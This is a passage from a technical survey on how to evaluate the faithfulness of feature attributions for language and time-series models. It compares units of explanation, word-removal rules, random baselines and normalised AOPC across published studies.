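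In one experiment, Amara and colleagues collected 22 cases in which Mistral 7B ignored a negation, for example by continuing "A father is not a" with "father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them. They conclude that the model's reasoning differs from a person's, but the experiment can't rule out a flaw in the attribution, which would produce the same result.

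### Spans of interacting tokens

Some tasks require a model to compare two texts. A fact-checking model reads a claim and a piece of evidence, and its verdict may depend on matching "the most populous county in the USA" in one with "Los Angeles County" in the other, so neither phrase is much use on its own.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compares three types of explanation for such tasks: single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans, where a span is an unbroken run of tokens. Each pair has one member in each text. The method for finding span pairs works like this:

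1. Calculate an importance score for every pair of tokens.
2. Treat the tokens as points in a network and the scores as the strengths of the links between them.
3. Run the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups of points with strong links inside the group and weak links to the rest.
4. Within each group, join neighbouring tokens from the same text into a span. The importance of a span pair is the average score of its token pairs.

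Spans keep phrases whole and record which phrases go together. However, their boundaries depend on the model and the attribution method, whereas SLIC computes superpixels from the image alone. Two attribution methods can therefore divide the same sentence differently, so there are no shared units on which to compare them.

### Comparing units of different sizes

These three types of explanation do not meet the requirement that units be of comparable size, since a token pair has two tokens and a span pair usually has more.

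Sun's remedy is to equalise the number of altered tokens. For each input, the evaluator counts the distinct tokens in the top span pairs, then takes the highest-ranked single tokens and token pairs until each selection covers the same number. A random baseline alters the same number on average. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency here measure only whether the predicted class changes, not how far its probability falls.

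Sun, who first published this work in 2025 with Atanasova and Augenstein, tested two models (BERT and BART), three ways of calculating attributions and two datasets. One dataset, FEVER, is about fact-checking, and the other, SNLI, is about whether one sentence follows from another. This makes 12 comparisons. In the table, the ranges cover the three ways of calculating attributions:

| Measure | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
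|---|---|---|---|
| Best comprehensiveness, out of 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Best sufficiency, out of 12 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement with human markings, BERT on FEVER (%) | 56.9–61.1 | 66.9–70.5 | 67.0–72.2 |
| The same for a random choice (%) | 63.1 | 65.9 | 67.5 |
| Help in predicting the model's output, BART on SNLI (F1 points) | 1.5–8.3 | 3.6–4.7 | 6.6–7.9 |

The last row shows how much the explanations helped a second model imitate the first. Span pairs were the most useful type in most comparisons. They also agreed with human markings better than single tokens did, but randomly chosen spans improved on single tokens by nearly as much.

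Sun attributes the low comprehensiveness of spans to words that contribute nothing to the prediction but are included with their neighbours. The result also follows partly from matching the number of tokens. Any set of spans is also a set of tokens, so the best choice of ten single tokens can't do worse than the best choice of spans with ten tokens in total. The sufficiency result therefore means that the single-token rankings often missed sets of tokens that would have preserved the prediction better. But on FEVER, span pairs did not clearly beat the random baseline on sufficiency, so their advantage there is weak.

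Matching the number of tokens makes the comparison fairer, but not completely fair. "Of" counts as much as "Angeles", and hiding a run of neighbouring tokens damages a text differently from hiding the same number of scattered ones. The metric also treats each pair as a set of individual tokens, so it doesn't test whether the explanation paired the right phrases. BERT and BART are small and old by current standards, and Sun did not include larger models like those used in chatbots because of the computing they require.

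### Sentences

Sentences avoid many of these problems. "Not bad" stays intact, and a text missing a sentence usually looks more normal than one missing words. Sentences are also easy to find. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) cuts a text at its line breaks, applies a standard sentence splitter and averages the token attributions within each sentence. A removal-based attribution method can remove whole sentences instead of averaging.

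Whether larger units improve an attribution depends on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces which earlier parts of a conversation influenced a model's response. With attention weights, sentences worked better than words, probably because attention often concentrates on punctuation and other uninformative tokens, and averaging over a sentence reduces this effect. With AttnTrace, words worked better and raised source recall by 0.28 on one of the two benchmarks. But the number of model runs grows with the number of units, which made words impractical at scale.

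*TokenShapley* (2025) also favours small units. On 197 examples, its token-level method had an accuracy of 82 to 85%, depending on the model, against 70% for a method that compares whole sentences. The two methods differ in more than their units, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison in *Tokengeist*, which changed only the units.

Using whole sentences as units loses detail, and a one-sentence review leaves nothing to rank. Another difficulty arises when the model generates text instead of choosing a class. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts comprehensiveness and sufficiency to this case by comparing the newly generated text with the original sentence. Removing the right source sentence may have little effect, because the model can still produce plausible text from what it learned in training. Scores also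 need to be compared with a random baseline here. A random choice of sentences scored below zero, so a method that scored zero would still have beaten chance.

### Concepts

Even removing a whole sentence doesn't remove information that also appears elsewhere in the text. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. The words "man" and "woman" indicate the applicants' gender, as does every "he" and "she", so removing any one of these words would leave the information intact.

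Matton and colleagues therefore use concepts as units, such as the applicants' genders or ages. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. In the nursing question, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74% of the time before the applicants' genders were swapped and 70% of the time afterwards, and its explanations never mentioned gender.

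These explanations are in ordinary prose rather than attributions, but the test still relies on perturbation. A concept's effect is how much the model's distribution of answers changes after the edit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between this effect and how often the explanations cite the concept as a reason. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. With so few questions, the 90% intervals are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o) and overlap too much to rank the models.

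*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) introduces UnCLE, a method that scores the importance of concepts instead of words. One language model extracts the concepts from a text, and another writes versions of the text with different combinations of them. LIME or SHAP then calculates an importance score for each concept. The altered texts are fluent, which reduces the out-of-distribution problem.

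UnCLE depends on the edits being correct. On four text datasets, 94.7 to 98.1% of the rewritten texts followed the instructions about which concepts to include. For two of these datasets, GPT-4o both extracted the concepts and checked the rewritten texts. The check also does not show whether anything outside the listed concepts changed, such as tone or length.

Using concepts as units raised AOPC by an average of 0.164 for LIME and 0.151 for SHAP across text and image models. Some of this gain may come from removing more information, because AOPC here removes a percentage of the units. In a review with 100 words and 4 concepts, removing the top 25% deletes 25 words if the units are words, but an entire concept, wherever it appears, if the units are concepts. UnCLE also takes longer to run because it calls a generative model.

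The main assumption behind concepts is that one can change each of them separately. Matton and colleagues state it openly and publish examples in which it fails:

- **Overlapping concepts.** For a patient with a heart attack, the list included both "reason for the medical visit" and "symptoms", with the same content: chest pain, sweating and nausea.
- **Incomplete edits.** When GPT-4o had to remove a patient's gender, it deleted "man" but left "he" and "his".
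- **Edits that change too much.** When it had to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman, it swapped their genders too. An effect on the answer could then come from either.
- **Incoherent results.** It removed an ultrasound finding from a question that went on to ask about "this adnexal mass".

Matton and colleagues found the edits good overall, and they suggest changing correlated concepts together. Concepts are still the hardest of these units to reproduce, because another researcher would need the same language model and instructions to get the same list, and even then the list might vary between runs.

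### Texts with known boundaries

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart et al., 2024) avoids having to find the right units by building texts in which the expected location of the evidence is known. It joins two or four texts, such as film reviews, into a "mosaic". Half of the pieces belong to the class being explained and half to other classes, in random order. An attribution for "positive" should then give positive scores to tokens from positive reviews and negative scores to tokens from negative ones.

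The TextFocus score is the share of attribution that ends up where it should:

TextFocus = (P₁ + N₂) / (P₁ + N₁ + P₂ + N₂)

P₁ and N₁ are the total sizes of the positive and negative attributions in the pieces of the target class, and P₂ and N₂ are the same totals for the other pieces. TextFocus divides each piece's contribution by its length so that long pieces don't dominate. Chance would give a score of about 0.5. TextFocus removes nothing, so it is not a perturbation metric and needs no replacement rule.

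Mariotti and colleagues tested six attribution methods on DistilBERT, a small language model, with three datasets. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, scored 0.918 on short film reviews, 0.830 on long ones and 0.943 on tweets labelled by emotion. LIME scored 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845 on the same datasets. The other four methods scored about 0.5 on all three. As a check, they applied integrated gradients to an untrained network, and the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.51, as it should if the metric depends on what the network has learned.

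A score near chance counts against an attribution method, because the test is easy. The pieces of a mosaic have known classes and are unrelated, so the content of one gives no clue to the content of another. Ordinary text has neither advantage. A review can praise the acting and criticise the plot in the same sentence, and the word "it" may refer to something two sentences earlier. A high score therefore shows that a method can find the right piece of a mosaic, but not that it can separate mixed evidence.

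TextFocus also gives little information about the order of importance within a piece. Suppose "The film is not bad" is one of the positive reviews. TextFocus would penalize the Shapley values of 0.35 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", because it counts a negative value in a positive review as an error. It would not penalize an attribution that gave 0.15 to each of the two words, although that attribution would misrepresent how the model responds to "bad" on its own.

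Mosaics have their own out-of-distribution problem, since a classifier trained on single reviews rarely sees two contradictory ones joined together. When Mariotti and colleagues repeated one sentence several times in a mosaic, the ranking of its tokens stayed much the same in each copy. Reordering the pieces of ordinary mosaics also made no significant difference. These checks make it less likely that position distorts the scores, but they don't test whether the model treats a review in a mosaic as it would on its own. Comparing a review's attributions in the two settings would test this directly.

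## Text: how the way of removing words changes the verdict

Even when researchers agree to use tokens as units, a perturbation metric needs a rule for what, if anything, replaces a removed token. A grey square can cover part of a photograph, but text has no equivalent. The same attribution can look faithful when the evaluator deletes words and worse than chance when it replaces those words with others.

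### What each rule does to a sentence

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works with, so an evaluator can alter either the text or the embeddings. Suppose an attribution picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive" in "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", and the evaluator wants to keep only those two words:

| Replacement rule | What the model receives |
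|---|---|
| Deletion | "gorgeous seductive", a shorter text in which the two words are now neighbours |
| Mask token | Five positions, three of which hold a special token for a hidden word |
| Zeroed embedding | Five positions, three of which hold only zeros |
| Blocked attention | All five words, but the network can't draw on three of them |
| Infill | The two words mixed with words from other texts, such as "gorgeous a seductive an" |
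| Soft erasure | All five words, each with some of the numbers in its embedding set to zero |

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing tokens from the input to the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far the models' accuracy fell. Every method removed the same tokens, so any difference had to come from the method.

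Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. On short film reviews, zeroed embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention did. The fifth rule, which averaged the prediction over likely replacement words from another model, was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution, but accuracy can also fall when a replacement word fits the sentence and changes its meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good".

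There is still no standard way to remove words. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces a token's embedding with the end-of-text token's embedding, and *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace characters. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention, because deletion would shift the remaining tokens and require tokenising the text again.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) removes words by zeroing their embeddings, then repeats the test with padding tokens, which normally fill out short texts. It avoids start and end tokens where possible (Qwen, one of its models, uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text). Such tokens can attract a lot of attention, which is a reason to be wary of the rule in *DeltaTrace*. The ranking of the new attribution methods against older ones stayed the same on Llama and Qwen, so changing the rule doesn't always change the result. However, these two rules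 are quite similar, since both keep the text's length and put the same uninformative vector in place of every removed word.

### Soft erasure

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat a word as either present or absent. If two attributions have the same top two words, they get the same score, even if one gives the words equal importance and the other gives nearly all the importance to one of them. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes soft erasure to take these differences into account.

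Soft erasure scales each word's attribution to between 0 and 1 and uses it as a probability. To test comprehensiveness, it sets each number in the word's embedding to zero with that probability. A word with an attribution of 0.9 and an embedding of 1,000 numbers would keep about 100 of them. To test sufficiency, it keeps each number with that probability, so the same word would keep about 900. It applies to every word, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many count as important.

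Zhao and Aletras checked how often each metric gave a real attribution a better score than a random one, using five attribution methods and four datasets:

| Metric | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft erasure did better, but these figures are low. Without ties, a coin toss would score 0.5. Ties count against a metric here and may be common, because the formulas set every rise in the output to zero. Even so, the best of the four metrics rated the real attribution better only slightly more than half the time.

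Soft erasure also has a flaw, because the attributions determine how much of the text is kept as well as which parts. Huang and Chan describe this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, where they tested Llama on long film reviews using a version that keeps or zeroes each token's whole embedding. Random attributions kept 80 words on average, and the attribution method DeepLIFT kept 20. The random attributions scored higher on soft sufficiency, 0.132 against 0.087, probably because they left the model four times as many words. The same bias could have affected the comparison by Zhao and Aletras.

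Huang and Chan equalise the amount removed by raising every attribution to the same power, chosen so that the average reaches a set target. For example, squaring attributions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.5 to about 0.36 and keeps the order the same. With this correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested. But on comprehensiveness, three of the eight real methods still did worse than random on one model, and two did on the other.

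Most attribution methods beat random attributions only when more than half of the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this was because the models needed the context or because the methods ranked the top words badly.

### The same two words under deletion and infill

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty changed how words were removed while keeping the attribution fixed. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: classifying short film reviews (SST-2), classifying long film reviews (IMDB), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) and sorting news by topic (AG News). For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the same dataset. They filtered out replacement tokens that gave away a class, such as words of praise.

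Their score, normalised score retention (NSR), is the share of the model's evidence that survives:

NSR = [ s(kept words) − s(empty text) ] / [ s(full text) − s(empty text) ]

Here s is the model's score for the class it predicted. NSR subtracts the score for an empty text because the model scores some class higher than the others even without any words. An NSR of 1 means that the kept words preserve the full prediction, and 0 means that their score is no higher than that of an empty text.

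In their example, the model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text 0.50. After deletion, "gorgeous seductive" scores 0.72:

NSR = (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

After infill, "gorgeous a seductive an" scores 0.61:

NSR = (0.61 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.39

The attribution selected the same two words both times, but the share of evidence that survived fell by half. The infilled text is closer to normal length, but it is not normal English either.

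To judge whether 0.79 is good, Basu and Chakraborty draw 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and apply the same rule to them. The share that the attribution beats is its win rate. In the example, it beats 46 of 50 sets under deletion (92%) and 34 under infill (68%). The p-value counts the random sets that did at least as well:

p = (1 + 4) / (1 + 50) ≈ 0.10 under deletion

p = (1 + 16) / (1 + 50) ≈ 0.33 under infill

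So even a win rate of 92% on one sentence is only moderate evidence, and the conclusions have to rest on averages over many texts. The study used 500 per dataset. It calls a win rate above 60% faithful, 55 to 60% weakly faithful, 50 to 55% near random and anything lower worse than random. (It labels the 68% in the example weakly faithful, which doesn't match this scale.)

These are the win rates for attributions based on attention weights, in per cent, with deletion before the slash and infill after it:

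| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
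| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The largest change is in attention attributions for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, whose win rate falls from 86.4% under deletion to 42.6% under infill. An evaluator using only deletion would call them clearly faithful, while one using only infill would call them worse than random. How words are removed also changes which attribution method looks best. Gradient attributions for the same model and task scored 83.7% under deletion, slightly behind attention, and 83.4% under infill, far ahead of it.

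In 5 of the 28 comparisons, changing the rule for removing words moves the win rate across the 55% line. Under infill, the win rate falls below the line in four of them (GPT-2 and DeepSeek on SST-2, Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, and LFM2 on AG News) and rises above it for Llama 3.1 on IMDB.

Most changes are much smaller than the headline one. The median gap in the table is about 3 points, and all four gaps above 10 points are for the two Llama models. The study therefore shows that the rule can overturn a result, but not that it usually does.

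On the three tasks with short texts, deletion gives the higher win rate in 14 of 21 comparisons. On the long IMDB reviews, infill gives the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, whereas infill preserves its length. This is plausible, but four of seven is a slim majority, and the effect is large only for the Llama models.

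The words borrowed for infill can also carry evidence. The filter for AG News did not remove topic words. In a check of 490 infilled texts, 3.7% contained a word that should have been blocked. Win rates differed by 3 points between these texts and the rest, which was not statistically significant.

Mask tokens were not a usable alternative to deletion for these models. On 100 short film reviews, the win rate of GPT-2's attention attributions dropped from 59.8% under deletion to 12.9% with a token for unknown words and 13.4% with padding. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word rather than to fill in masked words, as BERT was, so its training did little to prepare it for a row of placeholders.

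The wording of the model's instruction can matter as much as the replacement rule. Across five instructions for SST-2, the win rate of GPT-2's attention attributions ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. GPT-2 was also poor at some of the tasks. With the standard instruction, it was right 31% of the time on e-SNLI, which is about chance for three classes. An attribution may still be faithful when the model is guessing, but a model that guesses is a weak test case.

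### What a random baseline reveals

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had a win rate below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. In one review, the gradient method selected "a" instead of "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", and its win rate was 0% under both rules.

Half of the 18 had win rates between 45 and 50%, so "no better than random" would describe them more accurately than "worse than random". The win rate expected by chance can also be slightly below 50%, because a tie counts as a loss. In a text of five tokens with one token kept, a fifth of the random sets are identical to the attribution's set, so a random attribution would win about 40% of the time. Ties matter less in longer texts, where identical sets are rare.

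These failures are noticeable only in comparison with a baseline. Basu and Chakraborty also compared ERASER's comprehensiveness with win rates in 120 tests on larger models, using steps of written reasoning as units. They counted comprehensiveness as positive above 0.5 and win rates as positive above 55%. The two measures disagreed in 53 tests, and in 49 of those only comprehensiveness was positive. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.86 but the win rate was 20%.

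Evaluators have used baselines of very different strength. *XU-RS* (2026) zeroes the embedding of the top-ranked token and compares the effect with the average effect for 20 randomly chosen tokens. This controls for the removal method and the amount removed, but the average of 20 random tokens is fairly easy to beat.

Hase and colleagues set a much harder test by comparing each attribution method with a random search, which tried random sets of words and kept whichever scored best on the metric. Both were allowed about 1,000 runs of the model. LIME lost to the random search on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. The random search has an unfair advantage because it optimises the score used for the comparison, but it also shows how far a method falls short of the score achievable with the same number of model runs.

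### Hindi and French

Splitting a word can dilute its importance, so one would expect attributions to do worse in languages whose words get split more. Basu and Chakraborty tested this with native reviews and comments in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. The table shows results for attention attributions from two of the models. "Splitting" is the number of tokens per character relative to English.

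| Model and language | Splitting | Win rate, deletion (%) | Win rate, infill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, French | 1.8× | 15.8 | 23.9 |
| GPT-2, German | 2.0× | 49.1 | 52.2 |
| GPT-2, Hindi | 8.1× | 65.4 | 68.8 |
| GPT-2, Chinese | 10.7× | 57.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1, French | 1.3× | 80.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1, German | 1.4× | 39.1 | 35.1 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 2.5× | 44.6 | 35.1 |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 4.2× | 49.1 | 37.3 |

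GPT-2 does far better in Hindi than in French, although its tokeniser splits Hindi more than four times as much. Llama 3.1 splits French and German almost equally, but its win rates in the two languages differ by more than 40 points. Splitting may still do harm, but it can't explain these results on its own.

The datasets are probably part of the explanation, since each language had different texts. When Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated 200 English film reviews into French, GPT-2's win rate was 37.6%, more than twice the figure for native French texts. The French figure also seems unstable, since GPT-2's attention attributions for French had a win rate of 49.0% in a separate test of how many tokens to keep, at the same 20% setting. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that these results are a poor basis for ranking languages.

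### Why AOPC differs between models

A random baseline supplies a reference point for chance, but a raw AOPC score also has a ceiling, and the ceiling depends on the model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with small formulas for which the correct attributions are known. Each takes four inputs, all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

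f₁ and f₂ both output 1 before any inputs are removed. Removing the inputs of f₁ one at a time in the correct order produces cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an AOPC of 0.90. Both attributions are perfect, but f₂ scores higher because it relies mainly on one input.

Interactions between inputs also change the highest possible AOPC, as with the dog and its reflection. Suppose a model's output has two parts, worth 0.7 and 0.3, and each depends on its own pair of inputs. The highest possible AOPC is 0.60 if either input in a pair is enough to preserve its part, but 0.925 if both are needed, because removing one input then removes the whole part.

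Edin and colleagues measured these limits for real language models on short business reviews. The average upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on business reviews. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible score for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model. The limits also vary from one text to another. Their solution is to rescale each score:

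normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

If the lower limit were zero for both models, 0.25 would become about 0.83 for the RoBERTa model and 0.31 for the BERT model.

Finding the exact limits requires checking every order of removing the tokens, and 12 tokens have about 479 million orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one token at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates at each step. With five candidates, the search for BERT on a powerful graphics processor took about a minute for a 100-token text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text. News texts needed 1,000 candidates before the limits stopped changing, possibly because several words had to be removed together to change the output.

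Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was used to compare rankings before and after normalisation. For comprehensiveness, the correlation for rankings of models ranged from 0.93 on long film reviews to 0.25 on news. Rankings of attribution methods within a model changed much less, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. A raw AOPC therefore seems acceptable for choosing an attribution method for one model, but not for deciding which of two models is easier to explain.

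Earlier work gave reasons to distrust comparisons of raw AOPC between models. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) cites evidence that attributions from untrained models can score well above random masking. Edin and colleagues still found eleven studies in leading venues that made such comparisons, including the one by Hase and colleagues.

Normalisation doesn't remove the dependence on the replacement rule. Edin and colleagues used mask tokens for BERT and similar models, and end-of-text tokens for GPT-2, which has no mask token. The scores and the limits could change under another rule. The search for the upper limit may also find removal orders that lower the output by creating strange inputs instead of removing evidence.

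### Training a model to accept masks

BERT-like models are pretrained with the mask token, but usually with only 12 or 15% of the tokens masked. A perturbation curve masks up to 100% of them, and fine-tuning may also erase what the model learned about the mask token.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) deals with this by changing the fine-tuning. Half of the texts in each batch stay intact. For each of the others, the program picks a share between 0 and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. The model therefore learns to classify complete texts as well as texts with any number of masked tokens.

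Mask-trained RoBERTa models showed no overall loss of accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets, although training took up to about twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial reasoning tasks. With every word masked, a normally trained model did worse than always guessing the most common class. The mask-trained model did about as well as that guess, which is reasonable when there are no words to use.

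Madsen and colleagues also tested statistically whether the masked texts were unusual inputs for the network, by comparing its internal activations with those for randomly masked texts it should be able to handle. The mask-trained models passed in almost every case, while the normally trained ones often failed. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are normal, but few studies of perturbation metrics check this.

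On short film reviews, the area between the random curve and the attribution's curve was 51.6 for removing one word at a time and 12.2 for plain gradients. Multiplying gradients by the input and keeping the signs gave −3.7, worse than random. Removing one word at a time has an advantage here because it measures importance by masking, which is also how the metric tests it. The researchers also recalculated the attributions after each round of masking, so the test covers a series of explanations, not only the original one.

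This work dates from when BERT-like models were the usual choice for classifying text. Madsen and colleagues suggest ways to extend it to models that generate text, such as training those models with mask tokens, but leave the experiments for later.

### The model in use or an adapted one

Basu and Chakraborty argue for testing a model as people use it. Methods such as F-Fidelity further train the model to handle altered inputs, so they share ROAR's drawback that the tested model is not the one in use. Testing the model as it is also takes minutes instead of hours and requires no separate training for each dataset.

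Hase and colleagues accept part of this argument. They have no doubt that, for a given trained model, the output fell because the evaluator replaced some words and the model responds to that replacement in this way. But they object that the response may have little to do with what the model learned. Suppose BERT learns to judge single words as positive or negative and never sees the mask token during that training. Removing the only word then means comparing the model's output for "good" with its output for a mask. The model was never taught how to respond to the mask in this task, so the result depends largely on chance, such as the random numbers used to start training. People who read an attribution expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

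They therefore trained models on complete texts and on copies with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. It also almost eliminated the differences between replacement rules, which is strong evidence that much of the disagreement comes from unfamiliar inputs. With 80% of tokens removed, blocked attention and zeroed embeddings still differed by 2.23 points.

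But adaptation also lowered the comprehensiveness of sets found by random search by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues explain that an unfamiliar input can easily push a model to extreme confidence, so high scores are easier to find for an unadapted model. This is likely, but adaptation could also have taught the model to spread its reliance over more words, which would lower comprehensiveness for a legitimate reason. Comparing the two models' raw scores can't distinguish these explanations, for the reason Edin and colleagues give.

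*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness more strictly, allowing only removals that the model's training covered. By this standard, the ICE results for unmodified models don't measure faithfulness, no matter how many removal rules agree. The definition is clear, but under it people couldn't test most of the models they already use.

Someone who controls the training can avoid the choice by training the model to accept masks and then deploying that same model, as Madsen and colleagues do. For a finished model, testing it unmodified is more relevant, provided that the evaluator uses several removal rules and compares the results with random sets of the same size. Because the same rule is applied to the random sets, the comparison cancels the rule's average damage, but not damage that depends on which words remain. For example, "gorgeous seductive" reads more like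 a real review than "a movie", which might explain part of its higher score.

Agreement between rules is also more convincing when the rules differ a lot. Deletion and infill change a text's length and wording in different ways, so their win rates of 77.3% and 77.5% for Qwen on e-SNLI are better evidence than similar scores from zeroed embeddings and padding would be. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (Manna and Sett, 2024) avoids removing words altogether. It looks for pairs of nearly identical texts that get different predictions and checks whether the attributions differ too. An attribution that stays the same fails the test, but one that changes may still highlight the wrong words.

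## Time series: automatic segmentation against equal windows

A time series has no marks like the spaces and full stops that divide text, though even those aren't always the best places to cut. Its only ready-made unit is the single time point, which is a poor unit because, like a single pixel, it is nearly determined by its neighbours.

### Guessing a missing stretch

An artificial series makes it possible to calculate how poor. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value is a fixed share of the previous one plus new random noise:

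xₜ = 0.95 · xₜ₋₁ + noise

When the noise is scaled so that every value has a variance of 1, values h steps apart have a correlation of 0.95^h.

Suppose someone removes a stretch of this series and tries to guess the value at its midpoint. The nearest known values lie h steps away on each side, and each has a correlation of r = 0.95^h with the midpoint. The best linear guess is their sum multiplied by r/(1 + r²), which leaves this share of the variance unexplained:

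(1 − r²) / (1 + r²)

| Missing points | Steps from the midpoint to each known end | Variance left at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 9 | 5 | 25% |
| 19 | 10 | 47% |
| 39 | 20 | 77% |
| 99 | 50 | 99% |

Deleting a single point therefore removes only about 5% of the variation at that point, and the network can still get the rest from the neighbours. More distant values don't improve the guess, because in this kind of series the nearest known values already contain everything they could add. When the nearest known values are 20 steps away on either side, about 77% of the variance at the midpoint can't be predicted from them. At the outermost missing points of the same gap, that share is only about 10%, so even a long window is not fully independent of its surroundings.

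Longer windows are more independent, but they locate the evidence less precisely. If a model reacts to a spike of five points, a window of 39 points shows only roughly where the spike is. The last column of the table rises smoothly, without a step that would mark a window as long enough, so the series does not determine which length to use. Even the interval between time points depends on the recording device. If the same signal were sampled twice as often, neighbours would have a correlation of about 0.975, and a missing point would keep only 2.6% of its variance.

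Windows also make Shapley values cheaper to calculate. Ten windows have 1,024 combinations, while 4,767 single points have 2^4767.

Real signals often have more structure than this artificial one. A heart trace consists of beats, and a gesture has a beginning and an end. Segmentation algorithms are designed to find such structure.

### How the segmenters work

Equal windows need only one setting, the number of windows. In *TS-MULE*, Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021) raised the standard objection that a fixed border may split a meaningful pattern, and that a pattern may be longer or shorter than the window. To get a time-series counterpart of superpixels, they added several segmentation algorithms to LIME. In their preliminary tests, equal windows worked well on inputs of 24 time steps, while one of the new algorithms did better on inputs of 72. That algorithm compares each short stretch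 with the most similar stretch elsewhere in the series and places borders where the similarity changes sharply.

**Change-point detection** looks for moments at which the signal starts to behave differently. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, use a simple version to explain predictions of when an aircraft engine will fail. It chooses the borders that minimise

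total error = Σ (value − mean of its segment)²

The series 2, 2, 3, 2, 8, 9, 8, 8 has an error of 73.5 as one segment. A border in the middle is clearly a good cut and lowers the error to 1.5. But another border between the second and third values lowers it again, to 1.25, and the error reaches zero if every value has its own segment. Minimizing the error therefore can't determine how many segments there should be. The user has to set the number or add a penalty for each extra border, and the size of that penalty is also arbitrary.

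The autoregressive series would be another problem for this method, which looks for shifts in the mean. The series wanders up and down for long stretches, so the method would find borders in it even though the rule that generates the series never changes.

**ClaSP** tests each possible border by training a classifier to tell short stretches on its left from short stretches on its right. If the classifier succeeds, the two sides differ in shape, and the border is a good candidate. ClaSP can therefore find a change of rhythm even when the mean stays the same.

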